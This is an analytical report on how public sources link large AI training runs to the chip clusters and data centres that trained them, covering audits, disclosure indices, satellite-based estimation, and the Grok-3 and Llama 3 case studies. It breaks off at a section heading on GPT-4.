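# Linking Large AI Training Runs to the Hardware That Trained Them

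## Models, training runs and the machines that run them

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months. Companies announce new models and new computing clusters, but they only occasionally say which cluster trained which model. A claim that a particular cluster trained a particular model is an attribution. It is confirmed if the developer or the hardware's owner has made it publicly, and plausible if a known cluster merely fits what outsiders know about the model. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) checked the 25 largest known training runs and found a confirmed or plausible cluster for about half.

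### Runs, chips, clusters and hosts

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the words that follow, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. A training run is all of this computation for a model that the developer then releases. The term normally excludes the many experiments developers carry out beforehand to settle the design. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations per second.

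An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic used in AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. To decide whether an unfamiliar processor counts as an AI chip, Pilz and colleagues looked for circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, very fast memory, and support for number formats that use only 16 or 8 bits.

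A cluster is a large group of AI chips on one continuous campus. Pilz and colleagues, who call it an AI supercomputer, considered three other boundaries. A single building was too narrow, because fast networks can join neighbouring buildings. A radius of a few miles would have required exact addresses, which they mostly lacked. Counting any set of chips able to train a model together, wherever the chips stood, would have required network details that public reports almost never give. Some developers spread a run over several campuses, and under the campus definition such a run has no single cluster.

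Clusters contain different chips, so a count of chips can mislead. Analysts convert capacity into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the Nvidia H100's figure of 1.979 × 10^15, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, warns users of its cluster data that the unit is not well defined and gives only a rough sense of size. It works fairly well for machines built since about 2021 but less well for older ones. It is also based on peak speeds from data sheets, so it doesn't account for a poor network or immature software.

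The host is the company that owns or operates the hardware. It may also be the model's developer. For example, xAI, which makes the Grok models, owns the Colossus cluster in Memphis. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rented their capacity in 2026 from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* (2026). Google also owns hardware, but it rents out much of its compute or assigns it to other internal work, and a large portion never reaches its AI lab, Google DeepMind.

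More than two companies can have a stake in one machine, because one may own the chips, another the building, and a third may hold a long lease. In a policy brief on the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories", the think tank interface says hosts can fill a cluster by signing one anchor customer, often a frontier lab, or by selling capacity on demand to many clients. An anchor customer narrows the list of models that could have been trained on a cluster, while on-demand rental hardly narrows it.

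### The compute identity

Four quantities tie a training run to its hardware:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training**

Peak FLOP/s is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, and it depends on both the chip and the number format. Utilization is the share of that speed that the run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Estimation*, the methods page for Epoch AI's database of models, gives 30–50% as typical utilization for large runs.

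Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each. Together, the chips could perform 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If the run lasts 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, the training compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Records of real training runs are rarely so complete. OpenAI reported that ImageGPT, an image model it published in 2020, took roughly 2,500 "V100-days" to train, the V100 being an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit number format, for which the V100's peak is 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and a utilization of 30%. Multiplying these by 2,500 days of 86,400 seconds gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The calculation did not need the number of chips and the length of the run separately, since 100 chips for 25 days would give the same total as 25 chips for 100 days.

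The identity also gives the peak speed that the hardware must have had, which is training compute divided by utilization and by training time in seconds. Pilz and colleagues calculated this for the largest known runs, assuming 40% utilization. In the example above, the result is 10^19 FLOP/s, which could come from 10,000 of the chips or from 20,000 chips half as fast, so even an exact total does not identify the machine.

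The identity has no term for a cluster's location or owner. Knowing the cluster's name helps an analyst only with the first two factors, through the type and number of its chips. Even that number is an upper limit, because the developer may have used only part of the cluster. The analyst needs other sources for duration and utilization.

Training compute can also be estimated without information about the hardware. For a standard language model, it is about 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the figures, since the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilization. It lacked those figures for GPT-4, so it based its estimate on secondhand reports that gave a rough idea of the hardware and training time. Linking a model to its hardware matters most when the model is this poorly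 documented.

### How much of a link an outsider can know

A link can be known in part. It has six levels, and each gives an analyst something different to work with.

| Level | Example of what an outsider learns | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia, not Google or Amazon | Rules out clusters of other chips |
| Chip type | H100 | Gives the peak FLOP/s, once the number format is known |
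| Chip count | 8,000 | Gives the first factor of the identity |
| Host | A particular cloud company | Shows who else could confirm the link |
| Named cluster | One of that company's machines | Gives an opening date and a maximum size |
| Physical site | A campus at a known address | Allows checks against permits and satellite images |

Suppose a developer writes in a technical report that it trained a model called Heron on 8,000 H100s for 60 days. An analyst then knows the chips' maker, type and number, and can estimate the training compute fairly well. The analyst doesn't know who hosted the chips, because the developer might own or rent them. Some months later, a cloud company announces that the developer trained Heron on its service. This identifies the host, but the company runs three clusters with more than 8,000 H100s each, and the developer could have used any of them. An engineer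 then mentions in a talk that the team used "Cluster B". The site is still unknown if the cloud company has never published that cluster's location.

These facts may become public in a different order. A developer may show journalists around the campus without disclosing the chip count, so the public knows where the hardware is but cannot use the number of chips to estimate the training compute.

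A cluster can also keep its name after its hardware changes. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that Epoch AI opens a new entry in its cluster records when an upgrade raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips. "Cluster B" may therefore refer to different hardware in March and November, so an attribution to a named cluster needs a date.

### Two kinds of record

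Public information about models is collected separately from public information about clusters. Epoch AI keeps the best-known database of each kind, one with a row for each model and the other with a row for each cluster.

Epoch AI's model database covers 3,731 models, according to *Records*, the guide to its fields. The database gives a chip type for 32% of them, a chip count for 23%, a training time for 15% and the standard measure of utilization for 2%. The guide lists no field for a host, a cluster or a site.

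Epoch AI's downloadable file has two columns that DataHub, a site that mirrors the file, describes as the cloud vendor and the data centre used for training, but both are nearly empty. Malik (2026), who profiled the file for a university data analysis course in *CPSC 573 Final Project*, found a data centre listed for 66 of 3,237 models and a vendor for 53. The same file gave a chip type for 1,163 models.

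These counts are a poor guide to how often the largest runs have a known cluster, because the database goes back to 1950 and includes many small models. Among models with a chip count, the median is 32 chips, and people don't usually try to identify the campus that held so few.

The cluster record has fields for each cluster's chips, owner, location and main users, but none for the models trained on it. It lists users for 284 of 482 clusters, and the user is often the owner. For clusters in China, the public version conceals the names and rounds the figures, so an outsider cannot use it to trace a Chinese model to a named machine.

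Epoch AI has since stopped recommending this dataset. Its *GPU Clusters* page, which put the dataset's coverage at 10–20% of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025, now directs readers to a newer database of data centres. The newer database's *Methodology* estimates that it covers 46% of deployed AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The higher coverage helps attribution less than the percentages suggest. The database mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, including those that trained many earlier models. Its chip counts are also often estimates, which analysts make by measuring cooling equipment in satellite images, inferring the power supply, and working out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time. Even when analysts understand a site well, they sometimes do not know who uses it or how much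 of it, because rental terms are often secret.

To join the two records, an analyst could search the cluster record for machines that were large enough to provide the 8,000 H100s listed for Heron and open early enough to train it before its release date. Choosing among the candidates would take evidence that neither record contains, such as a statement by the developer, a press release from the host or a news report.

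Epoch AI's researchers drew some of their cluster entries from reports about training runs, so the entries for a model and a cluster may match perfectly because both come from the same sentence in the same paper. Pilz and colleagues therefore marked such cases separately in their audit.

### Who wants the link

Forecasters want to know which hardware trained past models because they judge future training runs by the sites now under construction. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI estimated that, if trends held, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and compared that figure with planned sites such as Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater. To interpret the comparison, forecasters need to know how much of a site a developer tends to use for a single run, and the natural evidence is past runs that have been linked to their sites.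 Trend analysts also need some knowledge of the hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of 4–5 times a year in the compute used to train notable models, and analysts need hardware details to work out how much of that growth came from more chips, faster chips and longer runs.

Governments have their own reasons to link training runs to hardware. The United States introduced export controls on AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024, and the type of chip can decide an enforcement case. Chinese companies imported some Nvidia chips legally, including the H800, and obtained others illegally, including H100s, so the words "Nvidia GPUs" in a Chinese technical report are not enough to tell whether the chips were obtained legally. In a September 17, 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz compared Chinese records of $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia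 in 2024–25 with Malaysian records of only $0.6 billion in exports, a pattern consistent with large-scale smuggling. Such trade statistics cannot show who received the servers or what was trained on them. For rules that impose duties on models above a set amount of training compute, a regulator needs only the total. The hardware becomes important when the developer has published neither that total nor the parameter and data counts needed to calculate it.

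## How often a link is officially confirmed

The most direct count comes from an appendix to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Pilz and colleagues had collected data on about 500 clusters from public sources and wanted to know how many important ones they had missed. They searched their data for the cluster behind each of the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's list of notable models as of March 1, 2025, and sorted the runs into four groups.

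| Group | Meaning | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (6) | The dataset has the cluster from a source other than reports on the run | Grok-3, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Llama 3-70B, Llama 3.1-70B, Llama 3.1-405B |
| Yes, from training run (3) | The dataset has the cluster only because of reports on the run | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Inflection-2, Reka Core |
| Matching, but unconfirmed (3) | The developer probably used a cluster in the dataset, but no public report ties it to this run | Grok-2, Nemotron-4 340B, Qwen2.5-72B |
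| No (13) | The dataset has no suitable cluster | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2, Inflection-2.5, GLM-4 (0116), GLM-4-Plus, Doubao-pro, Aramco Metabrain AI |

In the "Yes, from training run" group, the model and cluster entries share a source, so a match is not evidence that the search for clusters worked. It does show that somebody spoke publicly about the hardware.

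Twelve of the 25 runs, described in the paper as "about half", have a confirmed or plausible cluster. Nine runs (36%) have a "Yes" of either kind. Pilz and colleagues round this to one-third and describe it as the share of models for which they found official confirmation.

### Testing the "one-third"

The nine cases are weaker than the word "official" suggests. Pilz and colleagues attached a note to each of the six plain "Yes" rows, and five of those notes either contain a hedge or point to more than one machine.

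The dataset's note for GPT-4 cites a 2023 Associated Press article and states that OpenAI "likely" used a cluster in Iowa. The dataset lists this cluster as "Microsoft GPT-4 cluster", a name taken from the model. Mistral "likely" used Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, for Mistral Large. Meta "presumably" trained Llama 3.1-405B and Llama 3.1-70B on one of two clusters, listed as GenAI 2024a and GenAI 2024b. The note for Llama 3-70B omits "presumably" but also doesn't specify which of the two clusters Meta used. Only Grok-3 is linked without a hedge to one named machine, xAI's Colossus.

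The three rows marked "Yes, from training run" have no notes. Reports on each run described some hardware, and that description became the cluster entry. It is doubtful that Gemini 1.0 Ultra was trained on a single cluster, since Pilz and colleagues elsewhere cite a 2023 report on Gemini as an example of training across several campuses.

The confirmed share therefore depends heavily on the standard of proof. Each row of this table removes some runs from the row above it.

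| Runs counted | Number of 25 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed or plausible cluster | 12 | 48% |
| Either kind of "Yes" | 9 | 36% |
| Leaving out notes with "likely" or "presumably" | 5 | 20% |
| Also leaving out the run tied to a pair of clusters | 4 | 16% |
| Also leaving out clusters found only through reports on the run | 1 | 4% |

The gap probably comes from inconsistent wording in the paper. In the caption to their results chart, Pilz and colleagues call a match unconfirmed if they found no *public reports* that the developer used the cluster for that run. A newspaper article is a public report, so GPT-4's match can count as confirmed even if neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has commented. But in their summary of the dataset's limits, they describe the same nine rows as having *official confirmation*, which is a stricter standard.

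Public sources link about one-third of very large runs to a cluster. In the audit, between one and four of 25 runs have a strictly confirmed link, meaning that the developer or host itself named the one machine used. The count is four only if developers or hosts were the source of the reports on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Inflection-2 and Reka Core, and each of those runs used a single machine.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 25, because three of the nine "Yes" rows are Llama models confirmed by the same post, in which Meta's engineers described one pair of clusters. Without that post, the confirmed share would have been six of 25, or 24%.

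### What the thirteen blanks mean

A "No" in the audit may mean that nobody has said where the developer trained the model, or that somebody has but the dataset lacks the machine. The second explanation is plausible because the dataset covers some companies far better than others. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it includes about 43% of Meta's H100s, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's, along with fewer than 4% of all Google TPUs. The audit results follow the same pattern. All three Meta models have a "Yes", while Google has one "Yes" that came from reports on the run and one "No".

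Developers' silence is still the better explanation for most of the blanks. Pilz and colleagues used reports on training runs as a source, so a developer's public statement about a large run would normally have led them to add an entry and move the model into the "Yes, from training run" group. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, they had several Google clusters to choose from and judged that Google had probably used none of them.

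None of Anthropic's three models among the 25 has a link, and only GPT-4 has one among OpenAI's four. Several developers have a "Yes" for one model and a "No" for its successor: OpenAI after GPT-4, Google after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral after Mistral Large, and Inflection after Inflection-2. xAI, by contrast, went from an unconfirmed match for Grok-2 to a named cluster for Grok-3. There are few cases, and the GPT-4 and Mistral Large links are hedged, but the pattern suggests that analysts cannot assume a developer that disclosed its hardware once will do so again.

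The audit's confirmation rate would be too high if many very large runs were missing from the list of the 25 largest. A model can be on that list only if someone has estimated its training compute, and estimates are easier to make for developers who publish details. A very large run that outsiders know almost nothing about could be left out.

### More matches in China, but no more confirmation

Pilz and colleagues also tried to match the 25 largest Chinese training runs to clusters, and found a confirmed or plausible match for 16 (64%). At face value, this suggests that Chinese developers are easier to trace than developers worldwide.

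| Group | 25 largest worldwide | 25 largest in China |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 4 |
| Yes, from training run | 3 | 4 |
| Matching, but unconfirmed | 3 | 8 |
| No | 13 | 9 |

The whole difference comes from unconfirmed matches. Eight Chinese runs have either kind of "Yes", compared with nine worldwide, so the confirmation rate is slightly lower in China.

An unconfirmed match is also easy to make, because it requires only a suitable machine that the developer probably used. One large known cluster can therefore provide a match for every model a company releases. Six of the eight unconfirmed Chinese matches are versions of Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Without those six, 10 of the remaining 19 runs (53%) have a confirmed or plausible cluster, which is close to the worldwide figure.

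The confirmed Chinese links also belong to comparatively small runs. Four Chinese models were in the worldwide top 25 by training compute: GLM-4-Plus, GLM-4 (0116), Doubao-pro and Qwen2.5-72B. Three of them have blank entries, and the fourth has an unconfirmed match. The Chinese models marked "Yes", including DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, all ranked below the top 25.

Outsiders cannot check the Chinese "Yes" rows as they can the others, because the public data hides the clusters' names and the table of Chinese runs has no notes. If the notes for the worldwide list are representative, notes on some of the four plain "Yes" rows would also include the word "likely".

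### Chip makers are easier to learn than clusters

Far more developers disclose what kind of chip they used than which machine they used. Pilz and colleagues also tabulated the chip makers in Epoch AI's records for 445 models. The maker was unknown for 226. Of the other 219, Nvidia supplied the chips for 144, Google for 72, Huawei for two and AMD for one. An analyst could name the chip maker for about half of these models, but most of the world's large clusters use Nvidia chips, so knowing that Nvidia was the maker doesn't identify the machine.

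A newer and larger survey, *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covers models that anyone can download. It examined the roughly 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, as of early May 2026. The researchers' software searched each model's description page, along with any linked research paper and code repository, for words associated with particular chip makers, such as "CUDA", the name of Nvidia's programming platform. Where the evidence was weak, a language model made the final judgment.

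More than 40% of the models had no recoverable sign of the training hardware. Nvidia was by far the most common chip maker, with signs of its hardware found for 1,581 of 3,876 models.

The method probably overstates how many developers disclosed their training hardware. Developers publish code for running a finished model (inference) as well as for training it, and a mention of CUDA may come from either. The search terms also include two Baidu chips that Ríos and colleagues label as meant for inference. The method also misses some developers, because the software did not track chip makers such as Cerebras, which trained a family of models on its own chips. The mentions it does find usually identify only the chip maker.

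Most of the 4,000 models are also far smaller than the ones in the audit. Their developers have already released the parameters, so they are probably relatively open about how they made the models. For comparison, Ríos and colleagues report that Epoch AI's notable-models data includes the training hardware for only 38% of the closed models in it, meaning those whose developers keep the parameters private. They add that the share of closed developers who reported their hardware directly must be lower, because some of Epoch AI's entries come from other sources.

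### The transparency index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have examined developers' statements and scored each company in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index covers companies that make foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for use in many tasks. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025.

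Nine indicators concern training compute. Three cover the amount of computation in the final run, the amount including experiments, and the length of the final run. Three more cover energy, carbon emissions and water, and one covers how the company divides its computing capacity among its teams. The other two matter most for a link. For "compute hardware", a company must disclose both the type and the amount of hardware, and for "compute provider", it must disclose the host. None of the nine definitions mentions a named cluster or a physical site, so a company could earn full marks on compute without identifying the machine.

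The average score on the nine compute indicators was 26%. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, scored 100%. DeepSeek was next with 44%, as it disclosed the length of the final run, the hardware, the host and how its capacity was divided. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero.

Wan and colleagues report that nine of the 13 companies disclosed their host. Four companies scored zero on compute, so the nine must be all the others. Google, xAI, Amazon and Alibaba each scored 11%, or one indicator of nine, so they disclosed their host and nothing else about compute. Meta scored two of nine for Llama 4, one for the host and the other for carbon emissions, since it published an estimate of 1,999 tons for the training. It therefore received no point for hardware. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, also scored two, but Wan and colleagues do not specify its second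 point. At most four of the 13 companies (IBM, Writer, DeepSeek and possibly AI21 Labs) therefore met the index's standard for disclosing the type and amount of hardware.

The number of disclosed hosts is less useful than it appears. Wan and colleagues say that the host is especially easy for most companies to disclose. A company that trains in its own data centres satisfies the indicator by naming itself. Outsiders learn very little from this if they already know that the company owns data centres, as with Google.

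There is good reason to trust the scores of zero. OpenAI prepared its own report for the index and still received no points on compute. Anthropic and Mistral did not submit reports, so the researchers searched public documents and then sent each company its draft scores to correct. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The points awarded are slightly less reliable, because a company could earn one without disclosing the information, by explaining that its cloud provider held it or that a contract prohibited disclosure.

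Full disclosure came from companies with small runs. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. The company Writer estimated that its model cost $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclosed least about the models that, by Epoch AI's estimates, used the most compute. Outsiders would most want to know what hardware those runs used.

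### Is disclosure getting worse?

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the researchers tightened several others. The compute indicators changed less than most, so what companies disclose about compute is easier to compare across years. In 2024 several companies revealed their training compute and hardware for the first time. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP that year but gave no figure in 2025.

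Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), seven of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted (30%) agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 14 of 19 (74%) the year before. Meta's overall score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, although IBM's and Writer's rose.

The documents in which developers traditionally describe their hardware have also become less dependable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released the one for Gemini 2.5 late, which British lawmakers criticized. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also says that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before, but this probably restates the index's result, so it should not count as a second measurement.

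### Leading models of 2025 and 2026

The index can be used to list what developers disclosed about individual models after the audit period. Most entries below are based on its scores, which rest on company documents and submissions. The Grok 3 entry comes from the audit, and the 2026 entries come from a survey that Ríos and colleagues published on June 4, 2026.

| Developer | Model | Most specific level on record |
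|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 (2025) | No host or hardware disclosed |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 (2025) | No host or hardware disclosed |
| Mistral | Medium 3 (2025) | No host or hardware disclosed |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Host |
| Amazon | Nova Premier (2025) | Host |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 (2025) | Host |
| Meta | Llama 4 (2025) | Host |
| DeepSeek | R1 (2025) | Host, with chip type and amount |
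| xAI | Grok 3 (2025) | Named cluster: Colossus |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Models up to June 2026 | No chips tied to a particular model |
| DeepSeek | V4 (2026) | Press reports of Nvidia and Huawei chips; the company's documents do not mention Huawei |

"Host" in this table means that the company met the index's standard for naming its host but not its standard for hardware. A company could disclose partial information, such as a chip type without an amount, and receive no point for it. The index also did not score whether companies named their clusters, so an interview or a host's press release may still have mentioned a particular site.

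Grok 3 has the clearest link to a machine of any model in the audit, but xAI met only one of the nine compute indicators. The machine, Colossus, had about 200,000 chips in March 2025, so xAI used at most that many for Grok 3. By contrast, DeepSeek disclosed the type and number of chips it used for DeepSeek-R1 and the length of the run, which are most of the inputs to the compute identity.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the hardest cases for 2026. Ríos and colleagues found public associations between each company and Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Neither company had disclosed which chips it used for which model, or in what proportions. In the audit, most of the uncertainty about a large model concerned which Nvidia cluster its developer had used. For these two companies, it is now also unclear who made the chips used for any given model.

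For Chinese models, the maker of the training chips has become uncertain for a different reason. DeepSeek trained V3 entirely on Nvidia hardware, but press reports suggest that it used both Nvidia and Huawei chips for V4. Ríos and colleagues found no acknowledgement of Huawei training hardware in DeepSeek's model descriptions or technical reports. Among notable developers, they found only one, Zhipu AI, whose documentation disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhipu AI makes the GLM models. They also found that some such information appears only in Chinese-language announcements, so a search of English sources will miss some disclosures.

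## How analysts match a model to a cluster without confirmation

When nobody has named the cluster that trained a model, analysts collect clues about the training run, eliminate the known clusters that could not have carried it out, and see how many remain. This can rule out a cluster quite firmly, but it is much less reliable for identifying the right one, because the public list of clusters is far from complete.

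### From clues to candidates

Analysts can use the chip type, the number of chips, the chip-hours (chips multiplied by the hours each one ran), the dates of the run, and any cloud company the developer rents from. The dates are often the hardest to find. A model's release date gives only the latest date its training could have ended, and training can end months earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

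Consider an imaginary model called Egret, which a developer trained with 12 million H100-hours on rented chips. An analyst assumes that the run lasted at most 100 days, or 2,400 hours, and ended by October 1. The developer then needed at least 5,000 chips. Suppose the analyst knows of six clusters:

| Cluster | Chips | Opened | Open to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 16,000 H100s | February | Cloud customers | Remains |
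| Birch | 10,000 H100s | July | Cloud customers | Remains |
| Cedar | 20,000 A100s | Previous year | Cloud customers | Wrong chips |
| Elm | 3,000 H100s | January | Cloud customers | Too small: needs 167 days |
| Fir | 30,000 H100s | March | Its owner only | Closed to the developer |
| Oak | 10,000 H100s | September | Cloud customers | Too late: needs 50 days |

Alder could have finished the training run in 31 days and Birch in 50. If the list of candidate clusters were complete and no other evidence favoured either one, each would have a 50% chance of being the cluster that trained the model.

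Gaps in the records make each of these tests less reliable. If the developer has disclosed the chip type, an analyst can rule out many clusters, but Epoch AI lists a chip type for only 283 of the 482 clusters in its older record, so the analyst has to decide whether to keep the other 199 as candidates. Whether the developer had access to a cluster is even harder to check because rental contracts are often secret.

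Reported cluster sizes can also be vague. Amazon Web Services once advertised clusters of "more than 4,000" A100s, and Pilz and colleagues had to turn such phrases into numbers. A cluster with many chips may also have a network too slow for a large training run. Pilz and colleagues still included clusters with poor networks, because an owner can usually upgrade the network for about 10–20% of the cluster's total cost.

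### How clusters become known

Company announcements are among the most important sources. Companies promote impressive machines in posts but often leave the number and size of their largest systems unclear.

Some owners also submit their machines to public rankings. The Top500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve systems of linear equations. Its entries usually give the number of cores a machine's accelerator chips have in total, so Pilz and colleagues divided that number by the cores per chip to get the number of chips. MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI, provides further entries.

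Participation in both is voluntary. For a cloud company, running the Top500 test takes a valuable machine away from paying work. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022. The test also uses 64-bit numbers, while developers train AI models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku get similar Top500 scores, but Eagle's peak speed on 8-bit numbers is nearly seven times higher.

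Pilz and colleagues automated a news search to find clusters missing from these lists. Their software ran queries such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" for consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025. It collected more than 20,000 web pages, from which the language model GPT-4o extracted the names and chip counts of any clusters mentioned. After removing duplicates, the researchers had about 2,500 possible clusters to check by hand. They also used Epoch AI's model records and lists of GPUs for rent.

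This approach can find only clusters that somebody has written about. Three of the search terms named particular Nvidia chips, and Pilz and colleagues say this may have slightly raised their coverage of those chips.

### Finding clusters from above

For its newer database, Epoch AI also looks for the buildings themselves. Its analysts search satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of cleared land there. They confirmed the owner by comparing the new buildings with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

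Permits can include details that can't be seen from above. Diesel generators pollute the air, so data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and local governments often publish the permit documents. An application may give the number and capacity of the generators, the address, the owner and blueprints.

The analysts estimate the number of chips from the cooling equipment. They measure or count the fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and convert that into the power available for computing. They then divide this by the power needed per chip, including its share of the servers and network. For chips not made by Nvidia, they allow 1.74 times the chip's rated power. A site with 100 megawatts for computing would therefore hold about 57,000 such chips rated at 1,000 watts each.

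Epoch AI's checks suggest the power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. In the example, that gives a range of roughly 41,000 to 80,000 chips, before allowing for a wrong guess about the chip type. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts' estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling almost exactly matched a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. Standard AWS buildings are harder to measure because they have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

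The chip type in these records is often inferred from the owner's identity. For example, if Google opened a site in early 2026, Epoch AI assumes that it contains a mixture of two recent TPU generations. Matching a TPU-trained model to that site by chip type therefore adds no evidence beyond the fact that Google owns the site.

Each entry in the newer database is also broader than a cluster. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Two buildings in one entry may therefore be unable to work on the same training run.

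### Grading owners and users

Epoch AI labels its claims about who owns and uses the chips at each data centre as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Its database lists a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites and at least one user for 71. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it lists Oracle as the owner and OpenAI as the user, both labelled "confident".

A separate, more detailed table records which chips were at each site on a given date. Each entry shows whether the chip type and number came from a company or from an estimate. For May 2026, the table lists 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips at Abilene, with both the type and number estimated. The analysts saw that a building had the same design as earlier ones but slightly larger cooling units, which suggested the same number of servers with more power per server. That fitted the B300, whose sales were rising at the time. Epoch AI names a user for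 161 of the table's 248 entries, or 65%.

These labels help with the access test. If OpenAI is labeled a "confident" user of Abilene, an analyst can keep Abilene on the list for an OpenAI model recent enough to have been trained there. But a lab can use a site for training, experiments or answering customers' questions, so even a "confident" label is not evidence that the lab trained a particular model there.

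The "certainty" field in the older cluster record instead describes how likely it is that a cluster exists roughly as described, and another field shows whether all the chips are on one campus. For their main analysis, Pilz and colleagues removed clusters that failed these tests, along with 92 possible duplicates. Removing duplicates takes false candidates off an analyst's list, but the cluster that trained the model may be among the uncertain ones removed.

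### Grok-3 and Colossus

The Grok-3 attribution is the least doubtful of the four that follow. Tom's Hardware, in *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025), reported that xAI had trained the model on 100,000 H100s at Colossus in Memphis. xAI both developed the model and hosted the cluster.

The number of chips is less clear. Social Media Today's report on the same launch described Grok-3 as "reportedly trained on 200,000 GPUs". The two figures may refer to Colossus at different times. According to Pilz and colleagues, the cluster's 200,000 chips in March 2025 were probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 newer H200s. xAI could have added chips during the run, or finished it before most of the new ones were ready.

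An analyst who knows only the cluster's name could be wrong about the chip count by a factor of two, and would need the run's dates to tell which version of Colossus xAI used.

### Llama 3 and Meta's two clusters

For Llama 3, Meta's documents provide most of the evidence. In an engineering post on March 12, Meta (2024) announced two clusters with 24,576 H100s each. One connected its chips with RoCE, a technology for fast data transfer over Ethernet, and the other used InfiniBand, a competing kind of network. Meta mentioned its "ongoing training of Llama 3 on our RoCE cluster" but did not say where either cluster was.

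This post alone doesn't make clear which Llama 3 models Meta trained on which cluster. In a second post, on June 12, Meta (2024) said it had used both clusters for Llama 3 and had trained the largest model on the RoCE cluster. The largest model is Llama 3.1-405B, which Pilz and colleagues had matched only "presumably" to one of the two clusters. Meta's statement settles which one and adds one run to the audit's strictly confirmed links.

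*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the 405B model on up to 16,000 of the roughly 24,000 H100s in its RoCE cluster. An analyst who had assumed that Meta used the whole cluster would have overestimated the number of chips by about half. The evidence for the chip count is better here than it is for Grok-3.

The paper also states that Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models over Nvidia's Quantum2 InfiniBand network. The InfiniBand cluster announced in March has the same kind of network, so it very probably trained the two 70B models in the audit. According to the paper, the RoCE cluster occupied a single data-centre building, but the paper does not identify it, and the physical site remains unknown.

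### GPT-4 and Iowa

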